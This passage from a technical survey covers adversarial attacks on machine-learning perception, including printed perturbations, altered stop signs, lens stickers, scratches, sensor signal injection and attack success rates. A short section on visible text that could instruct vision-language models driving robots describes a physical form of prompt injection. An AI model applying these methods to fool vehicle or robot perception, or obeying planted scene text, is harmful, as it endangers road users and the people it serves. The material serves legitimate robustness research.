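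A universal perturbation still requires write access, because the attacker has to add the same values to every frame. The same perturbation works on many images, whereas expectation over transformation produces a change to one image or object that works across many views. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations were not automatically robust to transformations. A mark on the lens is the closest physical equivalent because it stays in nearly the same place in every frame, but it blurs or blocks light and cannot add chosen values to chosen pixels.

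### Working from a substitute model

The methods above need gradients, and therefore access to the target model's internals. A transfer attack uses gradients from a substitute model instead. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between labels. Serban and colleagues note that an input designed to fool a neural network can even fool kernel methods, a different type of machine learning.

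Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for each of six networks and tested it on the other five. The perturbations changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of labels on the other networks, compared with 77.8% to 93.7% on the networks they were computed for. The highest rates on other networks came from similar pairs. For example, a perturbation for VGG-16 changed 73.1% of the labels on VGG-19, which has nearly the same design.

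The choice of substitute strongly affects how well an attack transfers. Perturbations computed on VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on every other network, while those computed on GoogLeNet changed fewer than half on any of them. Transfer is also asymmetric, with 56.5% success from VGG-16 to GoogLeNet but only 39.2% in the opposite direction. An attacker who cannot query the target has no direct way to find out which substitute is best.

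These figures are ten years old, and some newer methods transfer much better, including the 2026 *CAA* attack on models built to resist perturbations. The figures are still useful because they compare the same perturbation with and without knowledge of the target. But they probably understate the difficulty of attacking a product. All six networks recognised the same ImageNet categories, and the researchers gave them the image data directly. A product's model may have been trained on private data and may receive its images from an unfamiliar camera. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, changing only the image processor defeated most of the perturbations.

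Transfer does not get the change into the model's input. A roadside attacker who knows neither the model nor the exact viewing conditions has to combine transfer with expectation over transformation and accept the losses from both. Multiplying the two success rates would not reliably estimate the combined rate, because they may not be independent. Images that survive a change of viewpoint may also transfer well, or the larger perturbation needed for one may help with the other.

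### Formal models of sensors and control systems

Control engineers were describing attackers by their access before most of this work on images began. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) places each attack on three axes: prior knowledge of the system, the ability to read its data during the attack ("disclosure resources") and the ability to affect its operation ("disruption resources"). An attack that only reads data is eavesdropping and does not disrupt the system. The attacker's action at any moment is a function of the prior knowledge and the data read so far.

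In a replay attack, the attacker records normal sensor data and later sends it in place of the real readings. Teixeira and colleagues point out that this requires no knowledge of the system's components. Someone who can copy and overwrite a car's camera frames could likewise record an empty road and play it back, without computing a gradient or knowing which model the car uses. Adversarial perturbations mostly interest attackers who have less access or who want the change to be hard to see.

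The framework also includes an anomaly detector, which compares sensor readings with the predictions of a model of the physical system and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. An attack that a person would not notice in a single image may still trigger the alarm if it contradicts the previous frames or the car's motion. Research on image classifiers usually tests one image at a time, without this constraint.

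Teixeira and colleagues complained in 2012 that most studies gave the attacker a great deal of knowledge and access, leaving much of the possible range unexplored. *TrISec* made a narrower version of this complaint in 2018. According to the 2025 review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, much of the literature still assumes, as a worst case, that the attacker knows the system fully. In the review's own model, the attacker can read and alter the data on some sensor and control channels.

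In these models, an attacker who has access to a channel can set its data. Signal injection gives less precise control. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) assumes that the attacker chooses only the signal to transmit, up to a maximum voltage. The circuit distorts this signal as it enters, and the converter that turns voltages into numbers distorts it again. The result is added to the genuine sensor signal rather than replacing it.

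Signal injection can succeed at three levels. An *existential injection* disturbs the reading without precise control over the result. A *selective injection* adds one particular waveform the attacker wants, and a *universal injection* can add any waveform the converter can represent. Digital attacks on images assume something close to universal injection, and knowledge of the current frame.

In this framework, read access matters even to an attacker who already controls the injected signal. If the true signal is $s(t)$ and the attacker adds $w(t)$, the sensor reports roughly $s(t) + w(t)$. To make it report $w(t)$ alone, the attacker has to add $w(t) - s(t)$ instead, which requires predicting $s(t)$. Giechaskiel and colleagues suggest doing this by monitoring the converter's output or using an identical sensor nearby. An attacker standing beside the road with a camera could use the second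 method, although the camera's view will not match the victim's pixel for pixel.

Giechaskiel and colleagues tested their definitions on a smartphone microphone, feeding the signal directly into the headphone socket. On their scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more vulnerable, disturbance scored 0.892 and a pure tone scored 0.562. Reproducing an exact waveform was therefore harder than causing an error. Yet the phone carried out complete spoken commands at 23 of the 26 transmission frequencies they tried. Speech recognition tolerates distortion, so the attacker needed only a signal the software would still recognise as the command.

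Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, extend this approach to sensors in general. They describe a sensor as a chain of components, each of which takes the previous output and some noise as its input. An attack adds a malicious signal to the noise at one or more components, so that the sensor reports

$$y = F(x_1,\; n + a'),$$

where $x_1$ is the physical quantity reaching the sensor and $a'$ is the list of injected signals. The term $n + a$ in the equation for the model's input follows the same idea. In their model, the attacker chooses what to emit on the basis of the desired reading, knowledge of the sensor, and a measurement of what the sensor is currently receiving. Accurate control requires this measurement, for the same reason that cancelling $s(t)$ does.

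This description helps a designer find where an attack could fail. An injected signal may have to enter through a wire, overload an amplifier and pass a filter before it reaches the output, and preventing any one of these steps stops that attack. The description also distinguishes blocking a sensor from deceiving it. The camera attacks that Yan and colleagues catalogued in 2020 blinded the sensor with strong light, and none made it report a chosen false picture. Attackers had already made microphones and some motion sensors report false signals of their choosing.

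*SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts sensor weaknesses by physical cause. In an out-of-range attack, the signal is of the type that the sensor measures but is too strong or has the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound aimed at a microphone. In a cross-field attack, the signal is of a different type, such as laser light that makes a microphone register sound. According to the review, most studies assume that the attacker can examine an identical device beforehand but cannot touch the victim's, and must judge success from indirect signs such as the system's behaviour.

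Neither of these models covers the whole path from scene to decision. Yan and colleagues exclude changes to the thing being measured, such as heating a thermometer with a hairdryer, and attacks on the digital link after the sensor. Xiao and colleagues exclude physical adversarial examples because these do not exploit a weakness in the sensor. Both models describe how far an attacker can move a reading, but whether the label changes depends on the machine-learning model that uses the reading. Small errors in a picture can change its label, and the voice commands show that an attack can still succeed when the signal contains large errors.

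### Why success rates do not rank the routes

With unlimited write access, an attacker can do anything to a recorded picture that the other routes can. Whatever an altered scene $s'$, lens $\ell'$ or injected signal $a$ would make the camera record, the attacker can write the same picture by choosing

$$\delta = c(\ell'(s', v),\; n + a) - c(\ell(s, v),\; n).$$

This applies only to the camera's data. Unlike a real obstacle, one written into the camera's image does not show up on the car's radar, so a system that compares sensors might notice the difference.

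However, digital studies usually limit changes, while many physical studies let a sticker change a small area as much as the ink allows. In the 100-pixel example, suppose a sticker covers 5 pairs and brightens each covered pixel by 0.2, ten times the digital limit of 0.02. The score rises by $5 \times (3 - 1) \times 0.2 = 2$, which flips the decision even if the camera averages the pairs.

The limits on different attacks cannot be converted into one another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limit the change to pixel values, Athalye and colleagues penalise visible colour differences, and Giechaskiel and colleagues limit the voltage of a transmission. A sticker's limit might be its area. There is no common unit for comparing a change of 10 brightness levels across a whole picture with a black square the size of a hand.

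The two success rates also measure different things. Athalye and colleagues' 96.4% is the average share of simulated views in which an image received one chosen label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' best result, 93.7%, is the share of images whose label changed to any other label. Ranking these figures would wrongly suggest that an attack becomes easier when it has to produce a particular label and survive rotation and noise.

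A fair comparison would use the same model, goal and limit on the change, and vary only the attacker's abilities. In theory, an extra ability could never reduce the best achievable result, because the attacker could ignore it. For example, an attacker who sees each frame can still add the same universal perturbation to all of them. Measured results may not follow this rule, since researchers use approximate searches that can miss the best attack. A physical attack with a higher success rate than a digital one may therefore reflect a larger permitted change, an easier goal or a better search.

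## Laboratory experiments with printed images and altered objects

### Printed pictures in front of a phone camera

An attacker without write access to the sensor pipeline can print an altered picture and let the camera photograph it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether perturbations survive printing and photographing in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They noted that all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had assumed an attacker who can feed data directly to the model.

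Their attacker had no write access but had full knowledge of the model, an image classifier called Inception v3. The researchers altered image files with FGSM, with BIM, and with a third method that takes many small steps towards the label the network considers least likely. No pixel changed by more than a set limit, which ranged from 2 to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They printed the altered pictures beside the originals and photographed the pages with a hand-held phone, in normal indoor light and roughly straight on. Software then straightened and cropped each picture before the network classified it.

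To measure the damage, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after some transformation $t$, such as printing and photographing. Let $C(x, y)$ be 1 if the network gives image $x$ the label $y$, and 0 otherwise. For originals $x_k$ with correct labels $y_k$ and altered versions $x'_k$, the rate is

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(x_k, y_k)\,\big(1 - C(x'_k, y_k)\big)\,C(t(x'_k), y_k)}{\sum_k C(x_k, y_k)\,\big(1 - C(x'_k, y_k)\big)}.$$

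The rate covers only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. It is the fraction of these that the network labelled correctly again in the photograph, so a high rate is bad for the attacker.

Each experiment used 102 images. The researchers picked them at random in one version and, in the other, preselected images for which the digital attack had worked with high confidence.

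| Method | Largest change per pixel | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| FGSM | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| BIM | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| BIM | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least-likely label | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least-likely label | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the methods. On randomly chosen image files with a limit of 16, the network's accuracy was 1% under the least-likely-label method and 36.3% under FGSM. On the photographs, it was 60.0% under the least-likely-label method and 36.4% under FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues think that the iterative methods rely on finer adjustments between pixels, which printing and photographing disturb. This would also explain why preselection backfired for those methods, since the most convincing digital results may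 be the most fragile.

The destruction rate can understate how often photographing defeats an attack, because a photograph counts as a surviving attack if the network mislabels it for any reason. In the last row of the table, the rate of 93.1% means that about 7% of the attacks counted as surviving, but the network also mislabelled 7.8% of the photographed originals in that experiment, so there is no sign that the perturbation still had any effect. In the first row, the network correctly labelled 81.8% of the preselected originals after photographing but only 5.1% of the altered versions, so the perturbation was clearly responsible for the difference.

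In a separate simulation with 1,000 images, changing the brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. This agrees with the 100-pixel example, in which averaging neighbouring pixels cancelled the alternating pattern.

Kurakin and colleagues did not adapt the perturbations to the camera, and they regard their success rates as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve. However, the conditions were mild, since the camera faced the page and software restored each picture to its original shape before the network classified it.

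### The 2017 dispute about distance and angle

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks on vehicles fail because a car sees a road sign from a changing distance and angle. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed the printouts from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The printouts were much smaller than real signs, so these distances represented a few metres on the road. The researchers then ran YOLO, an object detector, on the photographs. A detector draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it, whereas a classifier gives one label to the whole picture.

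At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected the stop sign in 65% of the photographs of unaltered printouts and in 29% of those altered with BIM. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the perturbation had almost no effect. The destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car might miss the sign at one distance but would recognise it at others, and that a simple majority vote over the frames would give the right answer.

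The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too, so an attack could make little difference. In one set of results, FGSM perturbations designed for a traffic-sign classifier also affected YOLO more at the longer distance. It found 47% of the perturbed signs at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered signs. These perturbations were coarser and so easier to see from further away. Lu and colleagues accept that a perturbation may work best at a particular distance, not necessarily the shortest.

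They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running at two frames a second. The detector rarely made a mistake, though in one run it took the sign for a sports ball in two frames, probably through ordinary error. But the researchers had not designed any of these perturbations to work from several viewpoints, and they acknowledged that their method needlessly targeted parts of the detector's output that had nothing to do with stop signs. They ended by asking whether anyone could build an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions.

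Athalye and colleagues responded with two solid objects, a turtle and a baseball, made with a colour 3D printer. They designed the surface patterns using expectation over transformation, which optimises the average result over many simulated views. The patterns were meant to make a classifier label the turtle "rifle" and the baseball "espresso", which were wrong labels chosen at random. The researchers photographed each object 100 times from many sides and classified the photographs with Inception v3, the network from the 2016 experiment.

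The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16%, and labelled it correctly in 2%. For the baseball, it gave the target label in 59%, another wrong label in 31%, and the correct label in 10%. It had correctly labelled unaltered copies of both objects every time. The other wrong labels were often related to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

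These results show that a change of angle is not enough to defeat an attack. They provide much less evidence about distance. In the simulated views used for the design, the farthest camera position was only 20% farther away than the nearest, whereas a car's camera may first record a sign from a hundred metres away before the car drives right past it. The researchers also made the objects themselves, as small replicas, so the attacker controlled the whole surface.

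Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, came closer to road conditions by altering full-size signs, either with a poster covering the whole sign or with a few stickers meant to pass for graffiti or street art. Their design method averages over simulated changes and real photographs of a sign from different distances and angles, because they doubted that simulation alone captures every physical effect. It also keeps the perturbation on the sign and favours colours that a printer can reproduce.

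The researchers attacked two small classifiers that they had trained, one on US signs and the other on German signs with US stop signs added. The fixed tests covered 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car as it approached the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier gave a stop sign the speed-limit label that the attacker wanted.

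| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Drive-by frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, and worked at every greater distance tested, up to 40 feet. With so few positions, this is only weak evidence against the expectation that attacks work less well as the camera moves away. Stickers also worked on other objects. A single sticker made Inception v3 label a microwave oven as a phone in nine of ten positions.

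The experiment still gave the attacker an advantage that would be missing on a road. The researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before passing it to the classifier, so they controlled part of the processing between camera and model. As a result, the perturbation always arrived in nearly the position and size they had planned for. When they cropped more loosely and at random, the share of pictures classified with the attacker's chosen label fell to an average of 70% for the US classifier and 60% for the German one. The classifiers still got the sign wrong in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The attacker also knew both models completely.

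### From classifiers to detectors

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues published a reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, that focused mainly on the hand-cropping. They ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos Eykholt's group had shared of the altered signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They gave no detection rates, on the grounds that the effect was too strong to need statistics.

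Lu and colleagues argued that a classifier for closely cropped road signs is useful only as part of a detector, and that a detector is harder to fool. One reason is that the classifiers had worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, where a few changed pixels make up a large share of the evidence, while each of YOLO's predictions draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings.

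The most interesting reason is that detectors place their boxes inaccurately. The usual measure of accuracy is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and a common standard accepts any value of at least 0.5. So a box of the right size can sit a third of its width too far to one side and still count as correct. A perturbation has to work despite such shifts, and in the 100-pixel example a shift of one pixel was enough to make the alternating pattern work against the attacker.

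These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but the experiment could not show that detectors are safe. Eykholt's group had designed the signs for two particular classifiers, so running them through YOLO, a quite different kind of model, was a transfer attack. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fools a detector.

Two months later, three of the four researchers produced one themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) designed patterns for a stop sign using frames from 12 videos filmed while approaching real signs. When they digitally inserted three of the patterns into video frames, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in only 12 of 260 frames. They then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real sign and filmed it from a passing car.

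Most of the patterns' effect disappeared in the physical test. Faster R-CNN found the signs with the two milder patterns in 54% of frames, the same rate as for an unaltered sign nearby. It found the sign with the third and most extreme pattern in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the unaltered sign. The unaltered signs were smaller and therefore harder to detect, so the comparison probably understates the patterns' effect. This is one of the clearest measurements of the gap between digital and physical attacks, because the researchers tested the same patterns, designed for the same detector, both digitally and physically.

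Even the extreme pattern worked poorly at close range. With the sky behind the sign, Faster R-CNN detected it in 48 of 51 nearby frames. Still, a car that first recognises a stop sign when it is almost there may not have room to brake.

Lu and colleagues also tried two simple filters. One, which halved the resolution and then restored it, undid all ten perturbations that they had designed for single images. It did not help with the extreme printed sign, which the detector found in 72 of 209 frames with the filter and 78 without it. The perturbations that Khalid and colleagues removed by averaging in *FAdeML* were fine patterns designed for single images. A pattern coarse enough to survive printing, distance and a moving camera will often survive a noise filter too, so attackers without write access may turn to perturbations that are harder for software to remove but easier for people to see.

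Small stickers on part of the sign mostly failed in these experiments, and Lu and colleagues suggested that the way detectors choose their bounding boxes acts as a natural defence. Two other groups weakened that conclusion within a few months.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) stated that their attacker knew the whole model but could not change the pixel values coming from the camera. They adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN and altered only the red part of a printed stop sign, leaving the white letters readable. In photographs taken indoors from 5 to 40 feet and at angles of up to 60 degrees, the detector identified their most successful sign as a person 87% of the time. They also report consistent errors in tests from a moving car. They made a stronger and a weaker version of each pattern. The stronger version was designed to survive physical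 distortions better, but it was more conspicuous.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues adapted their earlier method to object detectors. Their first perturbations failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, much as Lu's group had predicted. The revised method places the sign at random positions and rotations during the design. It also favours smooth patterns over speckled ones, which increased the distance at which the attack worked. The researchers designed a poster and a pair of stickers for YOLO v2, then also ran their videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the design. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

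| Detector | Alteration | Indoors | Outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2, used in the design | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2, used in the design | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, not used in the design | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, not used in the design | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

So stickers can hide a sign from a detector, at least over short distances. In the table, moving the stickered sign outdoors lowered the attack's success rate by about 21 percentage points on the known detector, and switching to the unfamiliar detector indoors lowered it by 26. Doing both lowered it by 66, more than the sum of the two. However, this is only one experiment on one kind of sign.

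Every missed frame counts as a success in these figures, including any in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, which in this version reported objects only at 80% confidence or higher.

### How long an attack has to last

Both sides of the dispute expected a car to combine several frames before acting. Lu's group thought that voting across frames would defeat the attacks. Eykholt and colleagues replied that their signs fooled YOLO v2 in most frames, so the attack would survive a vote. Their transfer results, however, support Lu's group when the attacker doesn't know which detector the car uses. Outdoors, Faster R-CNN still found the sign in about 60% of the frames with the poster and 81% of those with the stickers, so a majority vote would have detected it.

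If each frame fails independently, a majority vote raises miss rates above 50% and lowers those below 50%. When the car votes over five frames, a detector that misses the sign in 63.5% of single frames misses it in about 74% of votes, while a miss rate of 18.9% per frame falls to 5%.

Frames from a real approach are not independent. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that their stickers often failed as the sign was leaving the picture, when only part of the pattern was visible. Attack failures clustered at the end of an approach help a car far less than the same number spread over the whole approach. It would therefore be more informative to report the longest run of consecutive missed frames and the distance at which the detector first finds the sign reliably.

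The detector attack was also tested only at short range. The videos began 30 feet from the sign, a distance that a car at 30 miles an hour covers in about 0.7 seconds. A car that has to stop at the sign must detect it from farther away, and the experiment does not show whether the attack would work there. Eykholt and colleagues observed that at long distances, at sharp angles and in poor light, the camera records only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering, and the perturbation is lost. They left open whether the attack could defeat a complete control system, which would have to be tested on production vehicles.

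*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes the more basic objection that anyone who can put stickers on a stop sign can also put a bag over it, knock it over or cover it with a picture of another sign, all of which take less skill. Signs also blow down in the wind, and some junctions that should have one don't. A self-driving car therefore has to cope with missing signs anyway, and being able to do so also protects it against much of what the stickers could achieve.

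This is a strong argument against treating the altered stop sign as a likely crime. It is weaker for attacks that people would overlook, because somebody will soon remove a bag covering a sign but may leave graffiti on it for months. It also applies more to missing signs than to false ones, since a car that can handle a missing stop sign may still obey a false speed limit.

### Patches, faces and clothing

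An attacker who cannot alter the target object may still be able to put something else in view. Athalye and colleagues mention that another group used their method to design an "adversarial patch", a small printed picture that can be placed in any scene to produce a chosen wrong label. The patch partly resembles a universal perturbation of recorded data, because the attacker does not need to know what else the camera will see.

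Eykholt and colleagues tried something similar on a detector. They designed a sticker that does not look like a stop sign to a person, put copies on a cupboard and an office wall, and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers call this preliminary and think the rate varied so widely because they designed the sticker for too few conditions. The sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement all affected the result.

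People can also wear perturbations. In 2016, printed spectacle frames misled a face recognition model. Kurakin and colleagues point out that the frames cover few pixels but can change them a great deal, whereas the perturbations in their own experiments changed every pixel slightly. The spectacle-frame method used portraits taken from the front, with pose, distance and light varying much less than they would for a person walking past a surveillance camera.

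Lu and colleagues measured how much this variation matters for faces, although only in digital experiments. They used frames taken from different angles and distances to design perturbations that would hide one person's face from a detector. A small perturbation hid the face in all 60 frames used for the design, but the detector found it in 16 of 20 new frames. With a large perturbation, the detector found the face in only 1 of the 20. The attack failed entirely when they confined the change to a small region, such as the area a sticker on the forehead would cover.

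Clothing folds and moves with the body, so a pattern on it has to work under more varied conditions, but it also gives the attacker a larger surface than a pair of spectacles. Pasting a shirt-shaped pattern onto a person in an image file is still a digital attack. The success rate for Lu's two milder stop signs fell from almost complete to none, which is a reason not to treat such digital results as evidence about real garments.

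Whether an alteration works also depends on the type of camera. The 2026 study of person detectors in thermal images concerns cameras that record heat. A printed pattern may be nearly invisible to them, because ink changes a fabric's colour much more than its temperature. An attacker facing both an ordinary and a thermal camera would need an alteration that works on both. Testing with a single camera therefore gives an incomplete picture of the risk to a system that compares several sensors, just as testing on single frames does for a system that compares frames over time.

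### Written words in the scene

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* lists pedestrians in shirts printed with road signs among the ordinary problems for a self-driving car. A detector that reports a stop sign on such a shirt has recognised the picture correctly, but the car would be wrong to treat the picture as an instruction to traffic.

Written words could cause the same confusion in vision-language models, which process images and text together and can read writing in an image. Some robots use these models to decide what to do. If a model doesn't distinguish its user's instructions from other words in view, anyone who can put up a sign can try to instruct it. The attacker needs neither gradients nor read or write access to the sensor data. A substitute model would help for testing different wordings but isn't required.

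Most of the physical difficulties described above also become less important, because lettering is designed to be legible from different distances and angles, and models that read better will pick up the words more reliably. The attacker still has to guess whether the model will act on them. A trial should therefore record separately whether the model read the words and whether it followed them, since better vision would make reading more likely and better training could make compliance less likely. Simulated scenes can test compliance quite well, but they may overstate legibility if the inserted text is sharper or better lit than a real notice would be.

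### Sound played through the air

Attacks on speech recognition raise the same question of access. An attacker who plays a sound through a loudspeaker has to allow for echoes, background noise and the position of the microphone. Kurakin and colleagues cite work from 2016 in which Nicholas Carlini and others created sounds that mobile phones recognised as voice commands but that people heard as unintelligible speech. By Kurakin and colleagues' definition, an adversarial example would instead be a recording that seems harmless, such as a song, but contains commands that only the machine recognises. Such a recording is harder to make because the perturbation has to remain effective after travelling through the room without becoming obvious to listeners. In both cases, unlike in signal injection, the microphone works normally and records sound that is really there.

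## Laboratory experiments on lenses and sensors

A mark on a lens affects that camera wherever it goes, unlike an altered sign, which affects every camera that passes it. Researchers have marked lenses and have disturbed cameras from a distance with light, sound and electromagnetic waves. None of these methods gives the attacker write access, because the camera still makes its own recording. Many of them disrupt the picture, but fewer let the attacker control the model's output, and a single success rate can hide this difference.

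### Stickers on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, placed a transparent sticker with six small coloured dots over a camera lens to try to make an image classifier, ResNet-50, give every object of one kind the same chosen wrong label, such as "computer mouse" for any keyboard. They had full knowledge of the classifier.

The lens limits what such an attacker can draw. A dot on the glass is much too close to be in focus, so it shows up as a faint, blurred spot. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot makes the spot more transparent but no smaller. This puts the fine pixel patterns of digital attacks out of reach. Li and colleagues modelled each spot as a blend of the picture and the dot's colour,

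$$\pi(x)_{ij} = (1 - \alpha_{ij})\,x_{ij} + \alpha_{ij}\,\gamma,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the original pixel, $\gamma$ is the colour of the dot and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its opacity at that pixel. The opacity is highest in the middle of the spot and falls towards zero outside it. To get realistic values, they photographed scenes with and without a real dot and adjusted the model until it reproduced the difference. This left only the position and colour of each dot to choose.

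Once the sticker is on the lens, the attacker cannot adapt it to the scene. The spots stay in the same place in every frame while the keyboard moves, turns and changes size, so no spot can depend on covering a particular key. Like a universal perturbation, the pattern has to work on average over many pictures. Li and colleagues therefore looked for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f(\pi(x)), y) - L(f(\pi(x)), \hat{y})\big],$$

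where $x$ ranges over pictures of keyboards, $y$ is "keyboard", $\hat{y}$ is "mouse" and $L$ is the loss, as in FGSM. The expression is largest when the answer is far from "keyboard" and close to "mouse".

For the physical test, they filmed objects through five different stickers while varying the angle and distance. Each video had 1,000 frames.

| Object | Label the attacker wanted | Frames with that label | Frames with the correct label |
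| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyboard | Mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| Stop sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Stop sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% |

On average, the classifier gave the attacker's target label in 52% of frames and the correct label in 27%. The 52% is better evidence that the attack worked, because an unusual angle can also make the classifier miss the correct label. Li and colleagues point this out, but they give no results for the same objects filmed without a sticker. Ordinary errors rarely produce the label "guitar pick", however. The classifier gave it to 0% of unaltered street-sign photographs, so the sticker gave the attacker some control.

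The stickers worked better on video than in simulation, where six dots made the classifier label only 36% of keyboard photographs as mice. This may be because the photographs show many different keyboards and the video shows just one. If so, an attacker who wants a sticker to work on any keyboard should expect a success rate closer to 36%. The 49.6% success rate in the paper's abstract also comes from simulation, but with ten dots. Li and colleagues used only six on the physical stickers to keep them inconspicuous.

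### Hiding stop signs from a detector

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to object detectors in *The Translucent Patch*. Their patch had to hide every stop sign, wherever it appeared in the picture, while leaving cars and pedestrians detectable. They designed a pattern of eight blurred ovals for YOLOv5, again with full knowledge of the model. The design method lowered the detector's confidence in stop signs and made its bounding boxes less accurate. It also penalised any change in confidence about other objects and any colours that a printer could not reproduce.

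The researchers put the printed patch on a webcam and filmed a computer screen showing driving videos. The table gives the share of objects that the detector missed with the patch, out of those it had found without one.

| Patch on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised ovals | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Random ovals | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
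| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Random ovals hid about half as many stop signs as the optimised ones, so optimisation accounts for roughly 22 percentage points of the success rate. It hardly increased interference with the detection of other objects, which is good evidence of selective control. The plain patches hid far more signs but nearly blinded the camera, which a car could detect.

Zolfi and colleagues also observed that in most scenes the detector found the stop sign very late, leaving the car little time to respond. This delay matters more than the average over all frames, but they did not report the distance at which the detector found the sign.

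In digital tests, the patch also affected a detector it was not designed for. Faster R-CNN's average precision for stop signs, a score that combines missed signs and false reports, fell from 94.3% to 54.5%, while YOLOv5's fell from 95.2% to 52.7%. Eykholt's stop-sign stickers lost most of their effect when the researchers changed the detector and moved outdoors at the same time, and filming a screen indoors does not test whether this patch would too.

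The paper also includes a demonstration on a Tesla. It used plain red and cyan patches, so it shows the effect of coloured filters but provides no evidence about the optimised pattern.

### Scratches that need a bright light

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* uses lens scratches that resemble ordinary wear, whereas a printed sticker looks suspicious on close inspection. The scratches have very little effect until a bright, compact light shines through them, such as a headlight or the sun reflecting off a car's body. A scratch then scatters the light into a long streak across the image. The streak moves with the light, so it tends to stay near the car that carries the headlight, which makes it easier for one fixed scratch to work over many frames.

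The attack targets software that estimates distance from a single picture. Such a picture does not contain enough information to determine distance, so the models rely on learned cues such as outlines, shading and the point where an object meets the road. A streak disturbs these cues. The attacker chooses the angle and position of two scratches by simulating their streaks and testing them on a substitute model, using only its outputs and no gradients.

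The researchers measured the attack's effect as the change in estimated distance divided by the true distance. With simulated streaks on recorded driving scenes, the largest average shifts were 32% closer for one model and 36% farther for another, both at night. Random scratches shifted the estimates by at most 8%. Models that detect vehicles and place them in three dimensions were less sensitive, with average shifts of up to 8.5%.

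An attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which vehicles the camera will record. The researchers therefore tested scratches on new scenes and vehicles, at distances and angles similar to those used to design them. They emphasise a result in which about 90% of the effect remained, but across all 12 combinations of model, direction and time of day, the share ranged from 24% to 92%, with a median just over 60%.

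In the physical tests, two cameras mounted one above the other filmed an approaching car, one through a scratched cover and the other through a clean one. The researchers had no independent measurement of distance outdoors, so they used the estimate from the camera with the clean cover as the reference. The attack worked best when the car was between 15 and 30 metres away. In one daytime test, a car at about 20 metres appeared to be at 26. The reported shifts in estimated distance were about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night.

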